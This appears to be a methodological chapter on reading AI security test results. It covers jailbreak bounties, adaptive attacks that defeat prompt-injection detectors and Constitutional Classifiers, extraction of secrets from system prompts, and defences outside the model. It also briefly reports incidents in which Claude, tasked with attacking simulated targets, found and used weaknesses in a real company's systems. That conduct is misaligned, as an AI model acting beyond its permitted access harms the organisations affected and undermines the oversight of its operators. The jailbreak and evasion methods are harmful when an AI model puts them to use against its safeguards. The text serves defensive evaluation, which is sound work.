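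A clean report is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model, includes a recent example. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards without making the model worse at the task. OpenAI gave them more access than ordinary users have, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

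OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it implemented mitigations for them. Its internal testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. Both results can be true, since the internal testers knew more and a jailbreak that gives some help might not have met the firms' criteria. But someone who read only the firms' result could easily have concluded that there was nothing left to find. Later in the same document, OpenAI cautions about a different set of tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

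### Why a count of findings is not a rate

If the report on the office assistant lists 12 findings and the report on a rival product lists 5, the rival isn't necessarily safer. Its testers may have had less time, a narrower scope or less skill. They may also have counted differently, since one tester might report a missing confirmation step once and another might report it separately for each of three tools.

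Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, studied the penetration-testing industry and concluded that market failures at the beginning and end of engagements had left clients with "ambiguous and inconsistent services". The parties agree on the scope at the beginning and the testers write the report at the end, so counts of findings from different testing companies may not be comparable.

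A count of findings isn't a rate because it has no denominator, and the number of attempts in the log isn't a suitable one. If the log shows 40 successes in 600 attempts, the 6.7% reflects how the testers spent their time, because they dropped ideas that looked hopeless and repeated those that worked.

With numbers this small, the comparison would be weak even if the same testers had spent the same time on both products and counted findings in the same way. If each finding were equally likely to come from either product, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would still occur about 14% of the time. Comparing what an attacker could achieve with each finding is more useful, because one finding that leaks contracts to any stranger matters more than eleven that produce a rude summary.

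### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean report should lower the estimated chance of a serious flaw, by an amount that depends on how good the testers are at finding such flaws. If 50 of 100 systems like the assistant have a serious flaw, testers who find such a flaw 60% of the time will catch 30 and miss 20. The 50 systems without a serious flaw will also get clean reports, so 20 of the 70 clean reports will be on flawed systems. The chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is therefore 20/70, or about 29%, down from 50%.

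If a second, independent team then tests those 70 systems, it catches 12 of the remaining 20 flawed ones and misses 8. There are now 58 systems with two clean reports, and 8/58 is about 14%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw beforehand and d is the testers' chance of finding it, the chance after one clean report is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table shows how much both inputs matter.

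| Chance of a flaw beforehand | Testers' chance of finding it | After one clean report | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 88% | 75% |

The last row is the realistic one for jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly attacks the safeguards of leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it said it had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. Given that record, anyone assessing a new model should start out nearly certain that it has a universal jailbreak, and a single clean report should barely reduce that certainty.

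The figures for two reports also depend on the teams being independent. If both teams use the same tools and try the same ideas, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed. If the second team would find only 30% of the flaws that got past the first, two clean reports leave a 22% chance of a flaw instead of 14%. A company can make the second team more independent by choosing a different supplier and withholding the first report until the second team has finished.

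#### Where the 60% could come from

The testers' chance of finding a flaw is usually unknown, and buyers seldom ask for it. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways to estimate this kind of figure. An organisation can plant flaws and see how many its testers find, or leave one team's findings unfixed and see whether a second team finds them.

For the assistant, the company could plant flaws in the test copy, for example by removing the confirmation step from one tool or excluding one file type from the detector. The testers shouldn't know which flaws are deliberate. If they find 6 of 10, the estimated share of flaws they find is 60%, with the same wide interval (31% to 83%) as for an attack that works in 6 of 10 tries. With those limits in the formula, a clean report would lower a 50% chance of a serious flaw to between 14% and 41%. Most companies wouldn't bother to plant ten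 flaws, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about, which testers may well find more easily than the kinds nobody has thought of.

A record of past engagements is another possible source. If four serious flaws that existed during a team's tests were discovered in the following year, the team missed at least those four. This count is incomplete too, since it leaves out flaws that haven't been discovered yet.

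Working out the result for several values, as in the table, is more honest than picking one. If a decision is sensible at both 30% and 80%, a better estimate is unnecessary.

### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and tag some animals, release them, then catch a second group and count how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method and says researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

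Suppose team A reports 12 weaknesses in the assistant, team B reports 10, and 6 appear in both reports. Team B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B finds half of all weaknesses, its 10 findings are half of a total of 20. The usual formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, gives the same answer:

total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found. The overlap can also be used to estimate each team's skill. For example, A found 6 of B's 10 weaknesses, or 60%. The 60% in the earlier calculation could be estimated this way, although that figure was for serious weaknesses and this one covers every kind.

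The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared findings. If someone decides that two similar findings are different weaknesses, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated total rises to 24, with 7 unseen. If the overlap is 7, the total is about 17, with 2 unseen. Deciding what counts as the same weakness is often hard. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives two reasons why the method fails for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash: this difficulty, and the fact that the two samples aren't independent.

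For human testers, lack of independence usually makes the estimate too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. Suppose all 6 shared findings are obvious ones, such as the assistant emailing outsiders without asking. Without them, team A has 6 findings, team B has 4, and they share none, which puts no upper limit on the total. If the assistant had 60 difficult flaws and the teams had found 6 and 4 of them at random, they would share none about 65% of the time. Counting the 6 obvious flaws, the true total would then be 66, although the formula gives 20.

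The estimate can also be too high, for example if the company asks one team to concentrate on email and the other on calendars, because they will then share few findings. *Vulnerability Forecasting* points out that the estimate is for code that isn't changing and may have little value when developers add flaws faster than they fix them. An estimate of 4 unseen weaknesses is therefore best read as "probably at least a few more", and difficult ones are likely to be over-represented among them.

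#### When a program generates the attacks

Automated attacks produce enough data for a different estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, where each distinct program behaviour is a species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably more to discover. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour.

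Suppose a program sends the assistant 2,000 generated injections, and 8 kinds of reaction appear exactly once. The chance that the next injection produces a new kind of reaction is about 8/2,000, or 0.4%, so the testers should expect to need about 250 more injections to see one. If none of the 2,000 leaked a file, *STADS* would use the same 0.4% as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* is far more pessimistic. It considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability and says it is unclear how many we should then believe remain. Much of the disagreement is about scope. The *STADS* bound covers only what that fuzzer can generate, but the total number of vulnerabilities includes those that only another method would reveal. For the assistant, the 0.4% would not cover a person who phones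 an employee and asks her to open a document. It would also be unreliable if the program adapted its injections as it went, because the estimator assumes that every input comes from the same source.

### Effort as evidence

A report is more informative if it includes how hard the testers had to work. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates this as "attack potential". Evaluators assign points for the time an attack took, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the product, their opportunity to reach it and the equipment they used. A higher total means the attack requires a more capable attacker.

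The points were designed for ordinary IT products, but the same five headings work for an assistant. The table describes two invented findings.

| | Leak through a calendar invitation | Injection that gets past the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to find** | Half a day | Eight days |
| **Expertise** | A competent tester | A specialist in attacking language models |
| **Knowledge** | The list of tools | The detector's score for every draft |
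| **Opportunity** | One document that an employee asks about | Forty emails to the same employee |
| **Equipment** | A mailbox | A mailbox and rented processors |

Both findings prove a weakness, but many more people could exploit the first, so the company should probably fix that one before the second. The second could become just as urgent if someone published the wording, because copying an attack takes far less effort than inventing one.

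This difference can be large. AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests. The first took 10 minutes because the expert could use a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as about 40 times more effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

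In more recent work on cyber misuse, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

These times depend on the type of misuse, the model and the attacker, so it would be a mistake to read them as a steady trend or as a rating for a whole model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, the same model takes about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds. Jailbreak times for the latest models from different companies range from about 30 minutes to five hours. A team that has broken three earlier versions of a model will usually start with better ideas than a new team.

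Expert hours are also becoming a less complete measure, because software does more of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send an AI system thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A report that lists "six hours" should therefore also include how many prompts the testers sent and how much computing they used.

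A search that uses a lot of computing can still miss things, though. OpenAI said that before previewing GPT-5.6, it had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. People who try a different approach can quickly find what a long automated search has missed.

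If the testers assigned to the assistant find nothing, their effort sets a lower limit on the work a successful attack would take. Two testers working for ten days spend 20 tester-days, so an attack would take people with the same skill and access longer than that, if one exists at all.

### Reading a retest

Suppose an attack on the assistant succeeded in 3 of 20 tries. The company changes a rule, and the testers repeat the attack 20 times without success. The report lists the attack as "fixed".

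After 0 successes in 20 retest attempts, the attack's success rate could still be about 14%, by the same calculation as for a test with no false alarms. That is close to the original rate of 15%, which is itself uncertain. With 3 successes in 20, the 95% interval runs from 5% to 36%, and an attack that works 5% of the time would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time. The retest therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that nothing changed. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of 0.23 for 3 of 20 against 0 of 20.

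A remaining success rate of 14% would matter because an outsider who sent five separate emails would have about a 53% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

| Failures in a row after the fix | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testers need 299 failed attempts in a row to bound the attack's success rate below 1%, and a single success means the attack still works. If each run takes two minutes, including the time to reset the mailbox, a script needs about ten hours. That is reasonable for a serious finding, but few people would do it by hand. When the remedy is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks every calendar invitation to an outside guest, testers can check the rule's cases directly and need far fewer model runs.

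These bounds apply only to the attack as the testers wrote it, so a retest also needs new wordings. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra separated three tasks that a retest can easily confuse: replaying known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of them, and searching for new techniques. In the cyber tests, the known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark, but the search for new techniques found further jailbreaks. Penligent reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI had found against GPT-5.6, and that AISI expected more red teaming to uncover similar ones.

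Sometimes nobody outside the company confirms the fix. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI broke those of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The new safeguards may have worked, but a report should still distinguish "the company says it has fixed this" from "the testers tried again and failed". In the second case, it should also give the number of attempts and new wordings.

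### The comparison with a financial audit

NCSC compares a penetration test to a financial audit (quoted in *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* on Ministry of Testing, a community site for software testers). A finance team tracks income and spending every day, and outside auditors check that its processes are good enough. Similarly, a penetration test should give an organisation confidence in its own way of finding and managing vulnerabilities, and shouldn't be its main way of finding them.

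On its page for buyers of approved tests, NCSC instead compares a test to a doctor's check for high blood pressure or cholesterol, which is meant to find problems so they can be treated before they do harm. The audit and check-up comparisons are both reasonable, but they lead to different readings of the same report. A patient with normal results is reassured about his health, while a company with a clean audit has learned something about its finance team and still has to keep accounts the next day.

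The audit comparison is the more useful one for the office assistant. It suggests asking why the company didn't already know about each finding. Before the engagement, the security team can write down the weaknesses it knows about and seal the list. If the testers report 12 weaknesses and 9 are on the list, the company's own process works fairly well, and the other 3 show where to improve it. If only 2 are on the list, fixing the 12 weaknesses won't be enough, because the process that missed 10 of them is still in place.

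The comparison with auditing has limits. Auditors work to detailed standards and have a set of accounts to check, whereas Knowles and colleagues found that penetration testers' clients get inconsistent services, and there is no complete list of the sentences that might fool an assistant. The comparison also depends on the organisation having a process to audit. A company that has never tested its assistant for injections will get a long list of findings from its first engagement, and that list may be incomplete.

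### What the report supports

A conclusion should name the version, the dates, the testers' access and effort, what they achieved, and the state of any fix. For the assistant, the evidence might support this sentence:

> Between 7 and 18 September 2026, two testers who had the assistant's documents spent 20 tester-days trying to make version 5.1 send a file from the contracts folder to an outsider. They found one way to do it, through calendar invitations. It worked in 6 of 10 tries before the fix and in none of 60 afterwards (95% upper bound on the success rate, 5%). They found no other way, though one may exist.

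## When a control scores well and is still broken

A detector can stop nearly every injection in a stored set and still miss one that someone keeps rewriting. Both results can be correct, because the people who wrote the stored attacks usually never saw this detector, while the person rewriting the injection is looking for whatever the detector misses.

### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one retrained model, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

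Three of the 12 controls add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model, four are detectors, and two run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each, the researchers picked the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work.

A language model attacked the detectors by writing injections, receiving the detector's score and the agent's response, and writing more, for up to 800 tries per case. The 80 cases came from AgentDojo, the simulation that Liu also used. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so the results measure the detector and the agent's model together. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo.

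| Detector | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The paper's text gives rates above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, slightly higher than those in its table. With 80 cases, the differences between those three mean very little.

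PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without any detector. Liu found that PIGuard flags about 30% of harmless tool outputs, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking many outputs whether or not they are malicious. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors would resist attacks even this well at an acceptable false-positive rate.

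The results for a second model, GPT-5 Mini, show another way a static test can mislead. The static attack succeeded 0% of the time, both with every detector and with none. A team that tested its detector this way would get a perfect result even with the detector switched off. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no detector and in 49% to 81% with one.

#### People against the program

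The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the program both attempted 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The program succeeded in 69% of them. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The comparison favours the people, because many of them could try a scenario that the program attempted only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A company that hires two testers should probably expect results closer to theirs than to the group's 100%.

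The share of the competition's submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. In one scenario, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard on than with it off for five of the six models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with it on and 9.3% with it off. PromptGuard is unlikely to help attackers. More likely, the two versions attracted people with different skill or practice. Dividing the successes in a penetration tester's log by the attempts has the same problem.

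#### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They didn't try to measure how hard it was. They also mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, so the 12 rates can't be used to rank the defences.

The study left out one family of defences, systems that decide which tools to call before they read any outside text. In most of the chosen cases, the attack could not have succeeded against these systems. "All 12 defences broke" is therefore a fair summary of the study, but it does not apply to every possible defence.

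### What a beatable detector is good for

People who deploy detectors can reasonably reply that few attackers are this determined. If most injections are copies of something an attacker found online, a detector that stops the copies is useful even though an expert could get past it. Nasr and colleagues agree, calling detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

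The two sides are mostly defending different claims. A static score is evidence that the detector flags about 70% of injections like those in the test set, while the adaptive result is evidence that someone with enough tries and feedback will probably get through. A vendor who says that the detector "stops prompt injection" needs it to catch injections like those in the test set and also to withstand an adaptive attacker, and Nasr and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it can withstand one.

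The detector's value to the office assistant depends partly on who sends the day's 10 injections. Suppose nine are copies and one comes from a person who wants the contracts and has spent a week rewriting his text. The detector catches seven of the copies and misses the other two and the rewritten one. Its true-positive rate is still 70%. If the assistant would have obeyed the copies, the detector prevents seven incidents a day, which is well worth having. But if the assistant would have ignored them anyway, the detector has stopped only attacks that would have failed without it.

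Detectors also make attackers work harder. In the table, the median number of tries before the first success rises from 13 with no detector to between 21 and 46 with one, excluding cases in which the attack never succeeded. An outsider might have to send an email for each try, and every flagged email gives the security team a chance to notice him. The study had no defenders who could respond to alarms, so it may understate how much a detector helps in an office where people read alarms promptly.

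However, an attacker may not need to test drafts on the company's system. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard, score every draft, and send only an injection that has already passed. The attacker would still have to guess how the company's assistant will respond to it. The feedback that Nasr and colleagues gave their program is therefore fairly realistic for a public detector and less realistic for a private one.

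### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone both red-teaming and offline scored evaluation, though not always on the same version. Two classifiers guard a Claude model. One screens the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

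The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two tests in the table. Anthropic's 2025 post of the same title reports the third.

| Test | System | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug bounty** | A prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 183 active participants, more than 3,000 estimated hours | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports |
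| **Automated score** | A later version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers |
| **Public challenge, February 2025** | A Claude model guarded against questions about chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

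All four successes against the classifiers came on the sixth and seventh days of the challenge, even though the first two results look like strong evidence that the classifiers would withstand it.

The bounty's clean result is less reassuring because a company could hardly sell a system that refused 44% of conversations. Participants in the bounty and the challenge spent roughly similar amounts of time, so one likely explanation for the different outcomes is that a more usable version was easier to break, although the questions and participants also differed. Anthropic describes the challenge's system only in general terms, so it may not be exactly the version that scored 4.4%.

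#### Why 4.4% did not rule out a universal jailbreak

The automated score is the share of prompts on a fixed list that worked, and a low score is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If an attack had an independent 4.4% chance of working on each of the eight questions, the chance of it working on all eight would be 0.044⁸, or about one in 70 billion. Participants made more than 300,000 attempts in chat, so under that assumption a full success would have been practically impossible.

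The assumption is wrong because a strategy that works on one question often works on the next, and people improve it as they go. The automated test did check for universal jailbreaks. The researchers looked for a single prompt transformation that got answers to all ten of their questions and found none, but they could check only the transformations on their list.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated judge told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who kept setting them off. Both differences make a real attack less likely to succeed, but they don't weaken the finding that a universal jailbreak existed for that version of the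 classifiers.

The definition of success also matters, because "no universal jailbreak" is a much narrower claim than "no harmful information". The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. In nine of the reports, more than six of the ten questions got answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report got fully detailed answers to more than five. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of the high-scoring answers were less helpful than their scores suggest, because participants had mainly exploited the judge, for example with very long answers that gained points through their length.

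When Anthropic announced the successor in 2026, it wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. That makes sense if the public challenge, which paid prizes, counts as a bounty, but readers could easily take this to mean the earlier bounty, which found none.

#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Human attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all the questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

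The new system screens every conversation with a check on the guarded model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which reads each reply together with the question. The system flagged 0.05% of a month of real traffic. During an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, people found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

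Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. The rate is 0.019 for the older design (13 in 695,000) and 0.005 for the new one (1 in 198,000). The new system may well be harder to break, but these counts are too small to show it. If the two were equally hard to break and each discovery were independent, the new one would do at least this well about 15% of the time. The rate also gives every attempt equal weight, regardless of who made it.

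Participants in the bounty for an intermediate version of the control found no jailbreak that answered every question in detail. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version's clean result comes from the same kind of bounty, so its participants may also have missed universal jailbreaks. AISI announced its automated jailbreaking technique a month after the paper appeared, so the January result may already be out of date.

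### When other parts of the system change the result

A control can also do badly in a system that stays safe, as the systems that Nasr and colleagues left out show. Suppose the office assistant has to choose its tool calls before it opens an invoice. When asked for a summary, it plans to open the file and write a reply, and a line in white type can't add an email to that plan. The detector could miss every injection in such tasks without any contracts leaving the company.

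This protection has limits. If an employee asks the assistant to read an email and do what it requests, the email has to influence what the assistant does. An injection can also do harm without causing a tool call, such as by putting the wrong bank details in a summary. The detector's 70% still matters in those cases, so the company should find out how many of its 2,000 daily tasks are of this kind before ignoring a bad score.

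A detector's mistakes can prevent harm. In some of Nasr and colleagues' cases, Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so the agent had nothing to leak. The researchers were right to exclude these cases, because an attack that fails by accident isn't evidence that the detector works.

A good control in the wrong place is more dangerous, because its score doesn't reveal the problem. During the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens (very roughly 100 words) reach the user after the flag. An offline evaluation of the classifier would have counted all those replies as caught.

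Sharma and colleagues didn't count this report as a classifier failure. That is correct for a study of classifiers, but a company that wants to know whether its product leaks has to count it.

The assistant could have a similar fault if its software passes a document to the model while still waiting for the detector's verdict. Testers can find this fault by sending a text that the detector always flags through every route the detector is supposed to screen, then checking the logs to see whether any of the text reached the model. This takes an afternoon and needs no skill in writing injections. The test doesn't measure how well the detector catches new attacks, but without it, testers may report a true-positive rate for a detector whose verdicts the software doesn't act on.

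### Programs that adapt their attacks

A program that rewrites its own attacks falls between a stored attack set and a human tester. It adapts, unlike the stored set, and it can run thousands of attempts overnight, which few companies would pay people to do.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran such a program against nine configurations, with more than 20,000 attacks in total. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's system prompt, and the program tried to get the chatbot to reveal them. In each round, it sent ten messages, kept the five that had made the chatbot leak the most, rewrote them, and tried some new approaches. Both the program and the chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

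One configuration placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. After 25 rounds, only 1 of 250 attacks had leaked anything, and it had leaked only a small part of the instructions. In round 277, the chatbot revealed nearly everything it was supposed to protect. The other configurations that relied on the model's own behaviour broke between rounds 49 and 247, and one that screened the user's messages broke in round 39.

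In each case, the leak scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. Every configuration that later broke had already leaked something after 250 attacks, but a team that stopped there could easily have underestimated the later jump. This is a good reason to run long tests, though the number of rounds before a configuration breaks depends on luck as well as on the defence. Most of these configurations had only one long run, so the order in which they broke isn't reliable.

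#### The output filter that leaked nothing

One of the configurations that survived was an output filter, which is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks, or 15,000 in all. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for this filter and a combination of all the defences, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.)

By the rule of three, zero leaks in 15,000 attacks puts the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%. That bound applies only to attacks like the ones this program produced, judged the way this study judged them.

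The judge checked replies for exact matches with the secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the prompt. The filter blocked replies that contained much the same text. A reply with a secret in plain form would therefore never reach the judge, and a reply with the secret reworded or encoded would pass the filter and score zero, so the experiment could hardly have recorded a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss reworded or encoded secrets, but they still describe the filter as having a perfect record.

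The filter also gave the program little to learn from, because the program improves by keeping the attacks that leak the most, and every attack scored zero with the filter on. A person might have guessed why the replies were disappearing and asked for the secret in another form. The 15,000 attacks also weren't independent, since many were rewritten versions of others, and each was a single message with no prior conversation.

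The filter is still a sensible control because it reliably stops a secret from leaving in plain text, even if an attacker persuades the chatbot to reveal it. To find out how often secrets get out in other forms, a team could give the chatbot invented secrets and have people, or a judge that doesn't use the filter's rule, read a sample of the replies that passed. Keeping real secrets out of the prompt would be better still, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

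Their most useful experiment was to remove the filter from the full set of defences. Without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never a secret. With the filter in place, the system scored zero leaks, which hid the small leaks that the other layers would have allowed. If a later update broke the filter, those leaks would reach users, and no one would have had any warning from the earlier test.

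The study also compared three models with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all three secrets in its worst result, which took 300 rounds. Because each model attacked a copy of itself, the results don't show whether Claude is better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them. Swapping the attackers would have distinguished between these explanations.

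Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. That is a reason to rely on the paper's numbers more than its advice, though it doesn't make the experiments wrong.

### Controls outside the model

Some newer defences sit between the model and its tools and decide which actions to allow, whatever the model has read, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most of the evidence for these defences comes from static benchmarks, which had also made the 12 defences look strong. The developers of one such defence, Progent, did try some adaptive attacks of their own.

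The protocol for testing these defences assumes an attacker who knows the policy. The attacker should search for text that gets a forbidden action approved, forge the labels that mark data as trusted, trick users into approving actions, and look for indirect ways to leak information. Testers should then report how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks still work, how often the system prompts the user for approval, and how much the control slows things down. Counting approval prompts is a good idea because users who are prompted about everything will learn to click "yes" automatically.

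Narisetty and colleagues first ran the protocol in a small test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the permissions and can widen them during a task. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and was tested on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, "adaptive" attack |
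|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The last column is much weaker evidence. The researchers wrote one attack template in advance, aimed at the model that sets the permissions, and didn't revise it after seeing the results, so the attack was tailored but static under the definition used here. It also did worse on average than the standard attack, possibly because wording meant to look safe to the permissions model was less likely to influence the agent. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better in each setting, which gives an average of 4.8%, still far below 25.8%.

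The zeros for the workspace setting can't be credited to Progent, since the attack never succeeded there without it either. In one case the researchers examined, the agent read the injection and simply answered the user's question. Outside that setting, the standard attack succeeded 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%, and made the agent use about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Some of the reduction in successful attacks may come from the agent getting less done.

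Narisetty and colleagues call the run a preliminary data point and note that nobody has peer-reviewed it. They also say that a stronger attack might still succeed, especially one that used only permitted actions. For the office assistant, such an attack might be an injection that changes the figures in a draft reply the assistant is allowed to write. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so an independent test with a stronger attacker would be more useful than a repeat of this one.

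### AI agents as penetration testers

The programs described so far mostly rewrite text for an entry point chosen for them. An AI agent with hacking tools can do more of a penetration tester's job, such as looking for its own way in and combining several weaknesses. If it attacks the whole system and adapts to what it learns, its work counts as an engagement even though no person types the attacks.

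The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are accidental evidence that current models can do some of this, since Claude found and used ordinary weaknesses in a real company's systems. Such an agent needs much firmer limits on its access than a human tester who has signed the rules of engagement.

Those incidents don't show how thorough such an agent would be. The models' task was to attack simulated targets, so the share of runs that reached real organisations isn't a success rate. A company can estimate how often an agent finds flaws by planting some in a test copy, as it would for human testers, and an agent can repeat the exercise many times at little cost.

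The company should estimate this separately for different kinds of flaw. An agent might find every weak password but miss that the assistant can attach a contract to a calendar invitation. Two runs of the same agent shouldn't count as two independent teams.

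## Choosing a test, and using both in order

The test a company needs usually depends on the claim it wants to make. To support the claim that its staff would notice an attack, it needs a red-team engagement, because a detector's score doesn't measure how people respond. To support the claim that a new version of a control is no worse than the last, it needs an offline scored evaluation, because two testers with ten days can't measure small differences in one part of the system.

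| Claim | Test | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "This version is no worse than the last" | Offline scored evaluation of both versions on the same cases | An interval for the difference that excludes any loss above a limit set beforehand |
| "Detector A suits our traffic better than B" | Offline scored evaluation of both on recorded tool outputs | More attacks caught at the same low false-positive rate |
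| "An outsider cannot reach customer files" | Penetration test of the whole assistant | A clean report after serious effort, though this only shows that these testers couldn't reach them |
| "Our staff would notice" | Red-team engagement without warning | A timeline in which staff stopped the attack before the file left |
| "This fix holds" | Retest with the original attack and new wordings | A long enough run of failures, or a correct result in every case if the fix is a fixed rule |

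Neither test can prove the word "cannot" in the third row. If the company wants to use that word, the best evidence is a permission setting that stops the assistant's account from opening any customer files, and a check that the setting works.

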